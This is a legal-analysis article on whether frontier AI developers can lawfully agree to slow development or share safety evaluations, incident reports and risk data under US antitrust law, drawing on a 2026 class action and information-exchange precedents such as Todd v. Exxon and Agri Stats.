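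### Amodei's request for a waiver

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers began publicly discussing a slowdown. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Holland & Knight summarises it, he proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each developer. Then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Finally, non-democratic countries would join. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Holland & Knight notes does not require competitors to coordinate.

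The second step does involve an agreement to hold back. Developers might agree on checkpoints that require a model with a certain dangerous capability to pass certain safety tests before anyone develops it further or releases it. They might also limit how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems. Amodei recognised that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports.

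AI developers who discuss evaluation results are exchanging information, which courts would normally judge under the rule of reason even without a waiver. Agreeing to train with less computing power is a promise to hold back, and a waiver that covered only conversations would not protect it. A waiver from the agencies would also not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and some sued within a week.

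### The class action of 18 September

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei on the day his essay came out. Six days later, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in the Northern District of California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and say that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

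According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes. They rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. For confirmation, they cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said a few days later that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

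The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They point to Amodei, who wrote that some of the coordination would need a waiver, and to Altman, who said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. This argument puts developers in an awkward position, because a careful company would ask the government for permission, and its caution could then be used against it. It would be a pity if lawyers responded to the case by keeping such questions private.

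The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July 2026, when senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A plaintiff can use that sentence to argue that slowing down alone was against each company's interest, which is one of the classic plus factors. But the signatories were asking governments to support a global slowdown, and the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine generally protects competitors from antitrust liability for jointly petitioning the government. The plaintiffs seem to accept this. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.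 They also do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Stan notes that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. They object to competitors agreeing to slow down together. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

### What stands in the plaintiffs' way

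The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies agreed on something specific. An executive who says the industry should slow down has stated an opinion, but he hasn't promised to delay a particular model or said for how long. The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors accepted a proposal without exchanging promises, but those distributors knew exactly what they had to do and did it. Amodei's second step was still a list of possibilities, and he had said that parts of it needed government support first. Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before it could "begin the work of providing this confidence", but that work could equally mean embedding evaluators or delaying models. Lehane's remark is probably the most useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns something the companies had already been doing. The plaintiffs could find out what that was in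 discovery, when the parties must hand over documents, if the case gets that far.

Damages would also be hard to prove. The subscribers must show that the alleged agreement made the products they paid for worse, which requires estimating how good Claude or Gemini would have become without it. The plaintiffs sued less than a week after the essay, which left little time for any such loss. An injunction fits their case better, because the Clayton Act lets a private plaintiff seek one against threatened harm.

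Another possible obstacle is arbitration. Companies' terms of service often require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, and a successful motion to enforce such a clause can remove a plaintiff's claims from court before a judge considers the merits. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since denied the company's bid to separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling, the latest reported, is procedural and gives little indication of whether the alleged agreement existed or was unlawful.

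Judges in two other California federal cases refused to send users' claims to arbitration, but avoiding arbitration does not guarantee that a claim will succeed. On 22 October, a judge refused to send a Grok subscriber's suit over automatic renewals to arbitration because xAI's sign-up page had not made the terms of service conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). In a case closer to *Buist*, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge refused arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

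If *Buist* survives a motion to dismiss, the judge will have to decide whether the subscribers can sue as a class. Mondaq calls this one of the most crucial phases of an antitrust class action, and notes that most such cases settle before trial because defendants who lose must pay triple damages. *Buist* may therefore end without a ruling on whether developers can agree to slow down.

Four non-profit organisations sued in a California state court in November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. They rely on the state's unfair competition law, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The companies sued include all four *Buist* defendants, who are accused in that case of agreeing to slow down.

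### The dispute over per se treatment

A pacing agreement is an agreement among developers to slow or limit the development or release of models. No court seems to have ruled on one. The argument for applying the per se rule is that competitors who promise not to develop or sell something have limited output, and courts have long treated bare limits on output like price fixing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that a formal agreement to pause risks per se treatment. Good motives would not exempt the agreement from the rule. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They said that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court condemned the boycott under the per se rule.

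A developer defending a pacing agreement could start with *Alston*, which requires considerable experience with a type of restraint before a court condemns it per se. Judges have no experience with a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. But the plaintiff would answer that judges have plenty of experience with limits on output, and that the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). Doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued in that case that courts knew too little about competition in health care to apply the per se rule. The Court said the rule did not need a new justification for each industry.

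The developer would do better to describe the agreement as a safety standard, because courts usually apply the rule of reason to product standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products. It still saw possible benefits when a private body bases its standards on expert judgment and prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the process. Amodei's checkpoints resemble such a standard much more closely if independent experts write the tests, rather than the developers themselves, and if each developer can release any model that passes without waiting for the slowest.

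The ancillary restraints doctrine could also help justify a pause if it is part of a genuine joint project. Two developers testing each other's unreleased models for three weeks might agree not to launch those models until the test ends. That promise is short and makes the test useful. A promise to slow all development for a year would be hard to defend as ancillary to the same test.

Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others, once notified, pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a serious risk if the developers formally bind themselves to do so.

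In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is more defensible, though one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. The developers could cite *Gibson*. Mondaq's *Antitrust* recounts that the trial court dismissed the claims in that case because the plaintiffs had not alleged a conspiracy among the hotels themselves. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2025. Merely buying the same service as a rival is not a conspiracy with that rival. But a hotel could benefit from pricing software even if no other hotel bought it, whereas a developer might sign the pausing contract only because its rivals were signing too. A court could then infer an agreement among the developers, as in *Interstate Circuit*, with the auditor in the cinema manager's place.

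A pause works only if developers trust each other to keep it, so they want firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed and what its terms were. A vaguer pause would be easier to defend in court, but developers could break it more easily.

A bare agreement among developers to slow down would probably be illegal per se. Developers would have a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason to a narrow standard that independent testers apply to one well-defined danger. Even then, they would have to show that the agreement serves competition, and courts may not accept safety as a justification.

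### From publishing a result to sharing a threshold

The table uses a hypothetical test that counts how many of 100 simulated company networks a model can break into without help. Developers A and B compete, and neither has market power so obvious that it would change the answers.

| What the developers do | What they have agreed | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes its model's score, 40 | Nothing | No case |
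| A announces that it will not release a model that scores above 50 | Nothing | No case |
| A says that it will hold back such models if B does too | Nothing, until B accepts | No case yet, but B's acceptance could create an agreement |
| A and B exchange scores for released models | To exchange data | Rule of reason |
| A and B exchange scores for unreleased models | To exchange data | Rule of reason, with more risk that a court infers a hidden agreement if delays follow |
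| A and B adopt the same test and both describe 50 as dangerous, but each decides what to do about it | To use a common measure | Rule of reason, unless a court infers a promise to hold back |
| A and B each promise the same auditor to hold back any model above 50 | Separate contracts, and perhaps an understanding with each other | Disputed |
| A and B promise each other that neither will release a model above 50 | To limit what they sell | Possibly illegal per se |

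The legal position first changes when A and B arrange to exchange scores. Until then A has acted alone, so Section 1 does not apply. A conditional announcement is riskier than an unconditional one because it reads like an offer. Anthropic has come close to making one in an essay that Felstead quotes, which said the company expected to slow down or pause for a time if its leading rivals did the same and everyone could check. The FTC can also sue over an invitation that nobody accepts, using Section 5 of the FTC Act. In 2006 it accused Valassis, which published newspaper advertising inserts, of using a conference call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. An invitation to delay dangerous models is a more sympathetic case than an invitation to raise prices, but a lawyer would still advise A to announce its own plans without mentioning B.

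The change is more serious when A and B give up their freedom to decide what to release. Their written agreement may say that each developer alone decides what to launch. That clause is useful, but a court will also look at how they behave. Suppose B's model scores 55 and B's safety lead phones A to ask whether A would hold back a model with that score. If A says yes and B replies that it will do the same, a court could find that they have agreed to limit what they sell, despite the clause.

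## How courts judge whether an exchange harms competition

If developers share risk data without agreeing to limit how they compete, a plaintiff has to show that the sharing itself reduced competition between them. Courts have decided such cases since 1921, mostly about building materials, meat and pay. None seems to have involved AI safety tests, so a developer's lawyer has to argue from cases about data sharing in other industries.

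### Lumber and flooring

Just after the First World War, 365 hardwood producers with about a third of the country's output joined the Open Competition Plan. Members reported every sale to a central office, including the price and the buyer's name, and estimated their future production. The office circulated this information to members. Its manager of statistics warned them against overproduction in letters and at frequent meetings, and prices rose steeply in 1919. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the members had unlawfully combined to restrict output and raise prices, though nobody had signed a promise to do so. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, thought the data helped small mills make informed decisions and worried that companies forbidden to share it would merge instead.

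Four years later the Court approved an exchange in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The 22 flooring makers reported their sales to their association every week, including the grade of wood, the price and the freight rate. The association compiled the figures and sent them back. In *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Judge Sunil Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois notes that the compiled information was widely available and differed little from what was already public. The reported sales had also already been completed, and no one proved that members had used the data to agree on prices or output.

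The flooring makers had about 70% of their market, roughly twice the hardwood producers' share, so market share doesn't explain why the hardwood producers lost. Their use of the data explains it better. The hardwood producers' office urged them to produce less, and they discussed future output, whereas the flooring association mostly told its members what had already happened.

### Boxes and gypsum

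In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the Southeast asked one another directly what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. They usually got an answer because each expected the same favour in return. The 18 defendants shipped about 90% of the boxes from the region. Boxes made to the same specification are much alike, so buyers chose mainly on price, and lower prices did not lead them to order many more. A company that knew a rival's price therefore had little reason to go far below it. The Court held the exchange unlawful because it kept prices within a narrow range, even though prices were falling and new box makers kept entering the market.

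*Container* left lawyers unsure whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. The Court answered the question in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case against makers of gypsum board who had phoned each other to check the discounts they were offering. In a footnote, the justices wrote that exchanging price data is not illegal per se, because it can sometimes make markets more competitive. They said courts should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices carry the greatest risk. They also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, which gives some protection to a safety team that shares data in good faith.

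### Todd v. Exxon and its two groups of factors

A federal appeals court developed the footnote into something closer to a checklist in *Todd v. Exxon* (2d Cir. 2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued Exxon and 13 other oil and petrochemical companies over how they compared pay for managers, professionals and technical staff. According to Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*, the 14 companies made up 80 to 90% of the industry, and the consulting firm Towers Perrin compiled and distributed the salary data.

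Jobs at different companies are seldom identical, which ought to make pay harder to coordinate. The companies had largely solved that problem. LexPlug's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* describes how they used jobs at Chevron as benchmarks and adjusted for differences with percentage "offsets". If a job at Exxon was 10% more demanding than its match at Chevron, the survey could adjust for the difference.

The trial court had dismissed the case. The Second Circuit reinstated it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court. She considered two groups of factors:

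| Group | Factor | More worrying when | In *Todd* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market structure | Concentration | A few companies have most of the market | 14 companies had 80–90% |
| Market structure | Interchangeability | Products or jobs are easy to compare | The offsets made different jobs comparable |
| Market structure | Sensitivity to price | Buyers or workers have few alternatives | Experienced staff allegedly had few comparable jobs elsewhere |
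| Nature of the data | Age | The data are current | Current salaries |
| Nature of the data | Whether it concerns the future | The data reveal plans | Planned salary budgets |
| Nature of the data | Specificity | Recipients can work out what one company does | Some averages covered as few as three companies |
| Nature of the data | Public availability | Only the competitors see the data | Employees did not see the data |

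Sotomayor gave significant weight to the secrecy of the salary data. PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit* quotes her as saying that giving employees the data "could have helped mitigate any anti-competitive effects". An engineer who knew that rival companies paid more could have asked for a raise or left.

No single factor decides a case. Todd only had to allege facts that made harm plausible, so the ruling helps plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss. It is much less useful for proving harm later, as buyers of turkey meat found in 2026.

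### Agri Stats

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, ran an information exchange for nearly all the large American producers of chicken, pork and turkey. DOJ sued it in September 2023, and six states joined the suit. DOJ challenged the exchange itself, which WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls rare. The antitrust agencies more often use an exchange as evidence of secret price fixing.

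DOJ's complaint, which appears in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes how the system allegedly worked. Agri Stats took data straight from the processors' accounting systems, audited it, converted it to common categories and sent back reports, often in less than a week. A processor had to supply complete data for all its plants to receive any reports. The reports concealed some identities but listed the participants, and Agri Stats refused to sell them to grocers, restaurants, farmers or workers. It also sold advice, which an executive at the pork company Smithfield summed up as "Just raise your price."

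The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains why DOJ thought Agri Stats's data exchange was harmful even without a secret agreement. A company that expects its rivals to see and match a price cut may not bother to make one. DOJ considers an exchange riskier when the data are commercially sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable, and when only one side of the market gets them. Reliability matters because companies that collude can catch cheats only if they trust the numbers, and Agri Stats audited its data.

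DOJ's economist, Marc Rysman, also tried to measure the harm. In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low prices rise. Rysman found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports showed as low as to cut one the reports showed as high. He also compared pork and turkey prices before and after Agri Stats suspended its reports on those meats in 2019 because of private lawsuits. Accounting for other influences, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. These are one side's estimates, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

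In February 2026, Judge John Tunheim refused to rule for Agri Stats without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties filed a proposed settlement in May. It bans the sales reports and most data on individual plants and companies. Agri Stats may still report other statistics if the data are on average at least 45 days old or, for data that reflect production decisions, at least 90 days have passed since the decision. It must offer most of its reports for sale to anyone on reasonable terms, and a monitor will check on the company for up to seven years.

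The American Economic Liberties Project attacks the settlement as a retreat in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. The settlement is looser than the old healthcare safety zone in one respect, because a statistic that covers at least half the sales in a segment needs data from only three processors, one of which may supply up to 70%. But the terms bind only one company and include a ban on sharing prices, so other industries cannot treat them as a new safety zone. Public comments were due by early August, after which the court could enter the judgment if it found that doing so was in the public interest. It was unclear in December whether the court had entered it, but a court order has required Agri Stats to comply with the terms since May.

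### The buyers who lost and the buyers who did not

Meat buyers brought their own suits over the same reports, with mixed results. In the pork litigation, Judge Tunheim let the claims proceed towards trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Agri Stats, Pork Producers Blocked From Ending Price-Fixing Case* (2025) reports. The buyers had evidence that processors tried to identify the sources of the anonymous figures and succeeded an estimated 60% of the time. A court in Illinois rejected a similar claim about chicken in 2023, partly because it thought the data was too old to do harm.

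Turkey buyers lost their information-exchange claims against five processors in July 2026. Agri Stats had supplied its reports to 80 to 95% of the turkey industry, and the parties did not dispute the relevant market. The buyers' experts explained how a processor could have calculated a rival's price from the reports. Judge Harjani wanted evidence that processors had done this, but found only scattered attempts, mostly by two companies. He held that theories about how companies could use the reports did not prove a substantial effect on competition.

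This is hard to reconcile with DOJ's estimate that turkey prices fell by up to 13.6% after the reports stopped. Part of the explanation is that the buyers argued the point badly. They gave the exchange claim five pages of a sixty-page brief and never explained how their own experts' models of turkey production applied to it. Harjani also wrote that other exchanges of Agri Stats data might still prove harmful. He let a separate claim, that three of the processors had agreed to cut supply, go to a jury trial due to begin on 8 October.

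### RealPage and year-old data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. DOJ sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations, but critics thought the data helped landlords charge as much as possible (Fortune, 2025).

Under RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department, its software generally may not use rivals' non-public data to recommend a rent for a particular apartment. RealPage may train the underlying models on non-public data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in effect. For example, RealPage cannot yet train on an 18-month lease signed 14 months ago. The models also may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department,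 RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*.

WSOC-TV reports that a judge has approved the settlement, so the 12-month minimum now applies to RealPage. The difference between that and the 45-day average for Agri Stats suggests that DOJ has no single age at which it considers data safe to share. In the Agri Stats case, DOJ explained that data several months old may still describe the current market if contracts are renewed only once or twice a year. Many apartment leases run for a year, while chicken prices can change weekly.

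### Two hotel cases about the same software

Two federal appeals courts have ruled in suits over hotels' use of pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson*, discussed above, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2026. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a suit over Atlantic City hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*.

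Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Atlantic City allegations. Each hotel allegedly gave the software its current, non-public prices and occupancy figures. The software combined these with rivals' data and recommended room rates, which the hotels accepted about 90% of the time. Overriding a recommendation took a special procedure, and each hotel got a score for how often it did so. Rates allegedly rose together even as occupancy fell. The trial court had found nothing linking the hotels to each other, partly because they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit thought the allegations, if true, could show a common plan. It said pricing algorithms were not inherently wrong and made no finding about how this one worked.

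Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes an arguable split, since the hotels in both cases allegedly accepted recommendations at similar rates and the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded. Arnold & Porter thinks the rulings are largely reconcilable, which seems the better reading. The Las Vegas plaintiffs never alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its analysis might change if the vendor had shared such data. The plaintiffs had also dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other through the vendor (a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy).

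Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (late November 2026) reduces both rulings to one test: if the algorithm pools competitors' non-public information, "the claim survives". That test is a fair guide to motions to dismiss, and Holland & Knight (2026) more cautiously describes a similar emerging consensus. But the turkey buyers lost at summary judgment even though the processors' data had been pooled, because at that stage they also needed evidence of what the processors had done with it. The Atlantic City plaintiffs will need the same kind of evidence if their case reaches summary judgment. Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to ask the Supreme Court for review first.

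These rulings also bear on the idea of a shared auditor who tests models and triggers pauses. If the auditor pooled all the developers' confidential results and recommended when each should release a model, and they nearly always complied, a plaintiff would compare the developers to the Atlantic City hotels.

### What the market for frontier AI might be

A court applying *Todd* to AI developers would need some idea of the market. It may not have to define the market precisely when the agreement is between competitors, but it would find the industry's structure hard to assess without knowing which companies are in it.

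Subscriptions to chat assistants are one candidate for the relevant market. The usual test is whether a single company that controlled all of them could profitably raise the price, typically by 5%. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $20 a month and cost $10 to serve, for a monthly profit of $10,000. At $21 the company earns $11 from each subscriber, so the increase lowers its profit if 91 or more cancel. If that many would leave for free assistants, or for ones built into their office software, subscriptions alone are too narrow a market, and the market should include those alternatives.

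Developers also sell access to their models to businesses that build products on them. These customers can send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and some can run freely downloadable models on their own computers. The market may therefore include dozens of suppliers for routine work but very few for the hardest work. A customer that has spent months adapting its product to one model may also be slow to switch.

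The third candidate market is research and development. It has no customers and no price, so a court would have to count the companies able to train a competitive next model. This market is probably the most concentrated of the three, and an exchange of results for unreleased models would affect it most directly. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together spend $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Not all of that is for training models, but the scale suggests how much money a newcomer would need to raise or how much computing capacity it would need to rent.

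### Working out how concentrated it is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add the results, so large companies count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 10,000. The table uses invented shares for two markets. The first has five developers, and the second is twice the size and also includes 20 small suppliers.

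| Developer | Share of narrow market | Squared | Share of wide market | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1,225 | 17.5% | 306.25 |
| B | 25% | 625 | 12.5% | 156.25 |
| C | 20% | 400 | 10% | 100 |
| D | 12% | 144 | 6% | 36 |
| E | 8% | 64 | 4% | 16 |
| 20 small suppliers | | | 2.5% each | 125 in total |
| Total | 100% | 2,458 | 100% | 739.5 |

In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which DOJ was still citing in May 2026, the agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100. If D and E merged, their combined 20% share would contribute 400 to the index, up from 208. The agencies would presume harm because the index would rise by 192. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, and the narrow market would have been just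 below it.

A score of 2,458 means the market is about as concentrated as one with four equal-sized companies. In a market like that, each company can probably follow what the others are doing, and courts worry more about an exchange. But the agencies wrote the threshold for mergers. Developers that swap test results remain separate companies, so the index doesn't change and no presumption applies to them.

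A low concentration score would not protect AI developers either. If the 18 box makers in *Container* had been equal in size, their combined 90% share would have produced an index of only about 450, and they still lost. The share of the industry that joins the exchange can matter more. The Agri Stats processors, for example, accounted for 80% of pork sales and more than 90% of chicken sales. AI has a similar body, the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry non-profit with a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If they all slowed down, customers would have few other sources of leading models.

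The wide market in the table has the same five developers with the same sales, but its index is less than a third as high. In a real case, each side would therefore spend heavily on experts to argue about which products belong in the market.

The index also doesn't capture how often the lead changes. If A and B swapped shares every six months, it would stay at 2,458. The American Action Forum, a think tank that wants light regulation of AI, describes leadership in the industry as "in constant flux". It offers no measurements, but frequent changes would help the developers in court. A company that expects to overtake its rivals soon has little reason to compete less hard now, and colluders struggle to maintain an agreement when their positions keep shifting. A plaintiff would answer that the lead mostly passes among the same few companies, and that regular news of rivals' progress could make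 them more comfortable with staying where they are.

The other structural factors probably favour developers. Models differ from one another in ways that boxes do not, so a developer can win customers with a better product as well as a lower price. Demand for AI also seems likely to grow when prices fall, so a developer has reason to cut them even if its rivals follow. Common tests could weaken the first point because they make different models easier to compare, as the offsets did for jobs in *Todd*.

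### Few cases about technical data

Nearly all the cases above concern prices, wages or output, and a rival can act on that kind of information immediately. A hotel that learns a competitor's room rate can change its own the same afternoon. Safety data usually affects competition less directly. A plaintiff would have to prove that a rival inferred from a test result how good a model was, guessed when it would launch, and then decided to charge more or work less hard.

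The American Action Forum thinks that sharing "non-economic data" is unlikely to raise competitive concerns. This is a sensible general rule, but the Forum cites no case to support it, and technical information can also affect competition. DOJ alleged this in its case against the car makers over their smog devices, though the settlement left the question undecided. In the Agri Stats case, DOJ observed that companies can become more efficient by learning from their rivals' methods, but may also invest less in new methods if rivals can quickly copy them. An AI developer that had to share every improved safeguard might spend less on developing new ones.

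If courts follow Harjani's approach, much will depend on the developers' own documents. In 2009 the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors that he saw "a lot of information from Agri Stats" showing that nobody would increase production, so it made no sense for his company to increase its own. The equivalent in AI would be an executive who tells the board that, judging by the shared test results, no rival will have a better model before the summer, so the company can postpone its own.

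## How sensitive evaluation results, incident data and risk estimates are

A developer can safely postpone a model only if it knows something about its rivals' plans. Some risk data could reveal a great deal about those plans, and the rest almost nothing. A lawyer reviewing a proposed exchange can therefore ask, for each item, what a competent rival would learn from it about the company's products, launch dates, costs or strategy, and whether the rival could have found that out anyway.

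A law-firm note on Mondaq compares sharing threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports to ordinary cybersecurity cooperation. It is more cautious about discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation. This rough division is a good start, but one document can contain both kinds of information, as when an incident report mentions a launch date. A capability score may also describe a model that anyone can already test.

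The table uses the features of data that mattered in *Todd v. Exxon* and adds whether the model is on the market, which had no equivalent in that case's salary survey.

| Question | Evaluation results | Incident data | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the information? | Sensitive while the tested model is among the best, much less so once newer models overtake it | Customer and usage details stay sensitive for months, but an attack method has little commercial value even when new | A forecast matters less once its date has passed, unless it shows how the company plans |
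| How specific is it? | A full test log reveals more than a score, and a score more than a pass or fail | Names, volumes and dates reveal more than a description of the attack | A named model and a date reveal more than a general level of concern |
| Is the model released? | If so, a rival can usually run a similar test itself | Usually, but an incident during internal testing can reveal an unreleased model | If not, the estimate partly describes a future product |
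| Is the fact already public? | Often, for released models | Sometimes, through the press or required disclosures | Seldom, apart from general statements |
| Does it concern the future? | Not directly, but a score for an unreleased model points to a launch | Mostly not, except for planned fixes | Usually, though the future conduct may be the company's or somebody else's |

It is hard to judge how old an evaluation score must be before it is no longer sensitive. The former healthcare safety zone accepted prices that were more than three months old, but a three-month-old score may still describe the best model on the market. In the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, estimates that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading US models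 and now take about four to six. On those figures, a score from last year probably describes something that several companies can now do.

### The same score before and after a launch

In the earlier hypothetical test of 100 simulated company networks, developer A sells a model that can break into 40 of them. If A gives that score to B, B learns little, because it can buy access to A's model and run much the same test. A's figure may be higher than the one B would get, since A can switch off the safety filters that would interrupt the test. The higher figure would be useful to B's safety team, but B could learn almost nothing from it about what A will do next.

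Now suppose A has a new model that scores 70, which B can't test because it won't go on sale for six weeks. B learns from the score that the model exists and is far enough along to evaluate. B can also guess that it will be a much better coding assistant, because breaking into networks takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing software. B might respond by cutting its prices before A's launch or bringing its own launch forward, which would benefit customers. But if B has an unreleased model that scores 75, it might decide that it is far enough ahead to put off an expensive launch until the autumn, and this is the reaction that concerns antitrust law.

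A defendant could argue that B would have guessed most of this from public trends. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. Three leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. A rival can therefore use the trend to predict roughly how good the best models will be, but not which company will be ahead or in which month. A sales department would want early notice of a 13-point lead over the other models.

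Developers also visibly compete on scores. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House official Ryan Baasch says that every week one lab's model is "leapfrogging the other in some benchmark". He meant this as evidence of a healthy market, but a plaintiff could cite it to argue that developers who show each other unreleased scores are giving advance notice of their next competitive move.

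The details recorded with a score can reveal more than the score. A full log may show how much text the model generated and how long each task took. Any customer can measure this for a released model, but a rival could use the log of an unreleased one to estimate what the model costs to run, and from that its likely price. Bad results are sensitive too. If A reports six weeks before a launch that its safeguards stop only 60% of attacks, B can guess that A will delay the launch or restrict who can use the model.

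### The attack, the fix and the business details

In the earlier malware example, other developers need to know how the criminals split up their requests and how to recognise the trick. This reveals very little about the first developer's business, because the criminals devised the method. The same is true of most technical traces of an attack. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists several that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks companies could usefully share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. If two developers have the same hash, they have almost certainly received the same prompt, and they can check this without showing each other what their customers write.

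A description of the fix is usually enough for an urgent warning. If A tells the others to examine requests from linked accounts together rather than one at a time, they can build their own filter. Handing over A's finished filter and its training examples as well would give away something A may have spent months developing, and leave A with less reason to develop the next one.

Business details in an incident report can be competitively sensitive. B's sales staff could use the names of affected customers to win them over while they are annoyed with A. A and B could also use such lists to avoid competing for each other's customers, which would be far worse legally. Usage volumes show how much A sells. Training details, such as how many chips A used and for how long, help a rival estimate A's costs and see which research A is paying for. A safety team hardly ever needs any of this to stop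 an attack, so the useful and sensitive parts of an incident report overlap less than one might expect.

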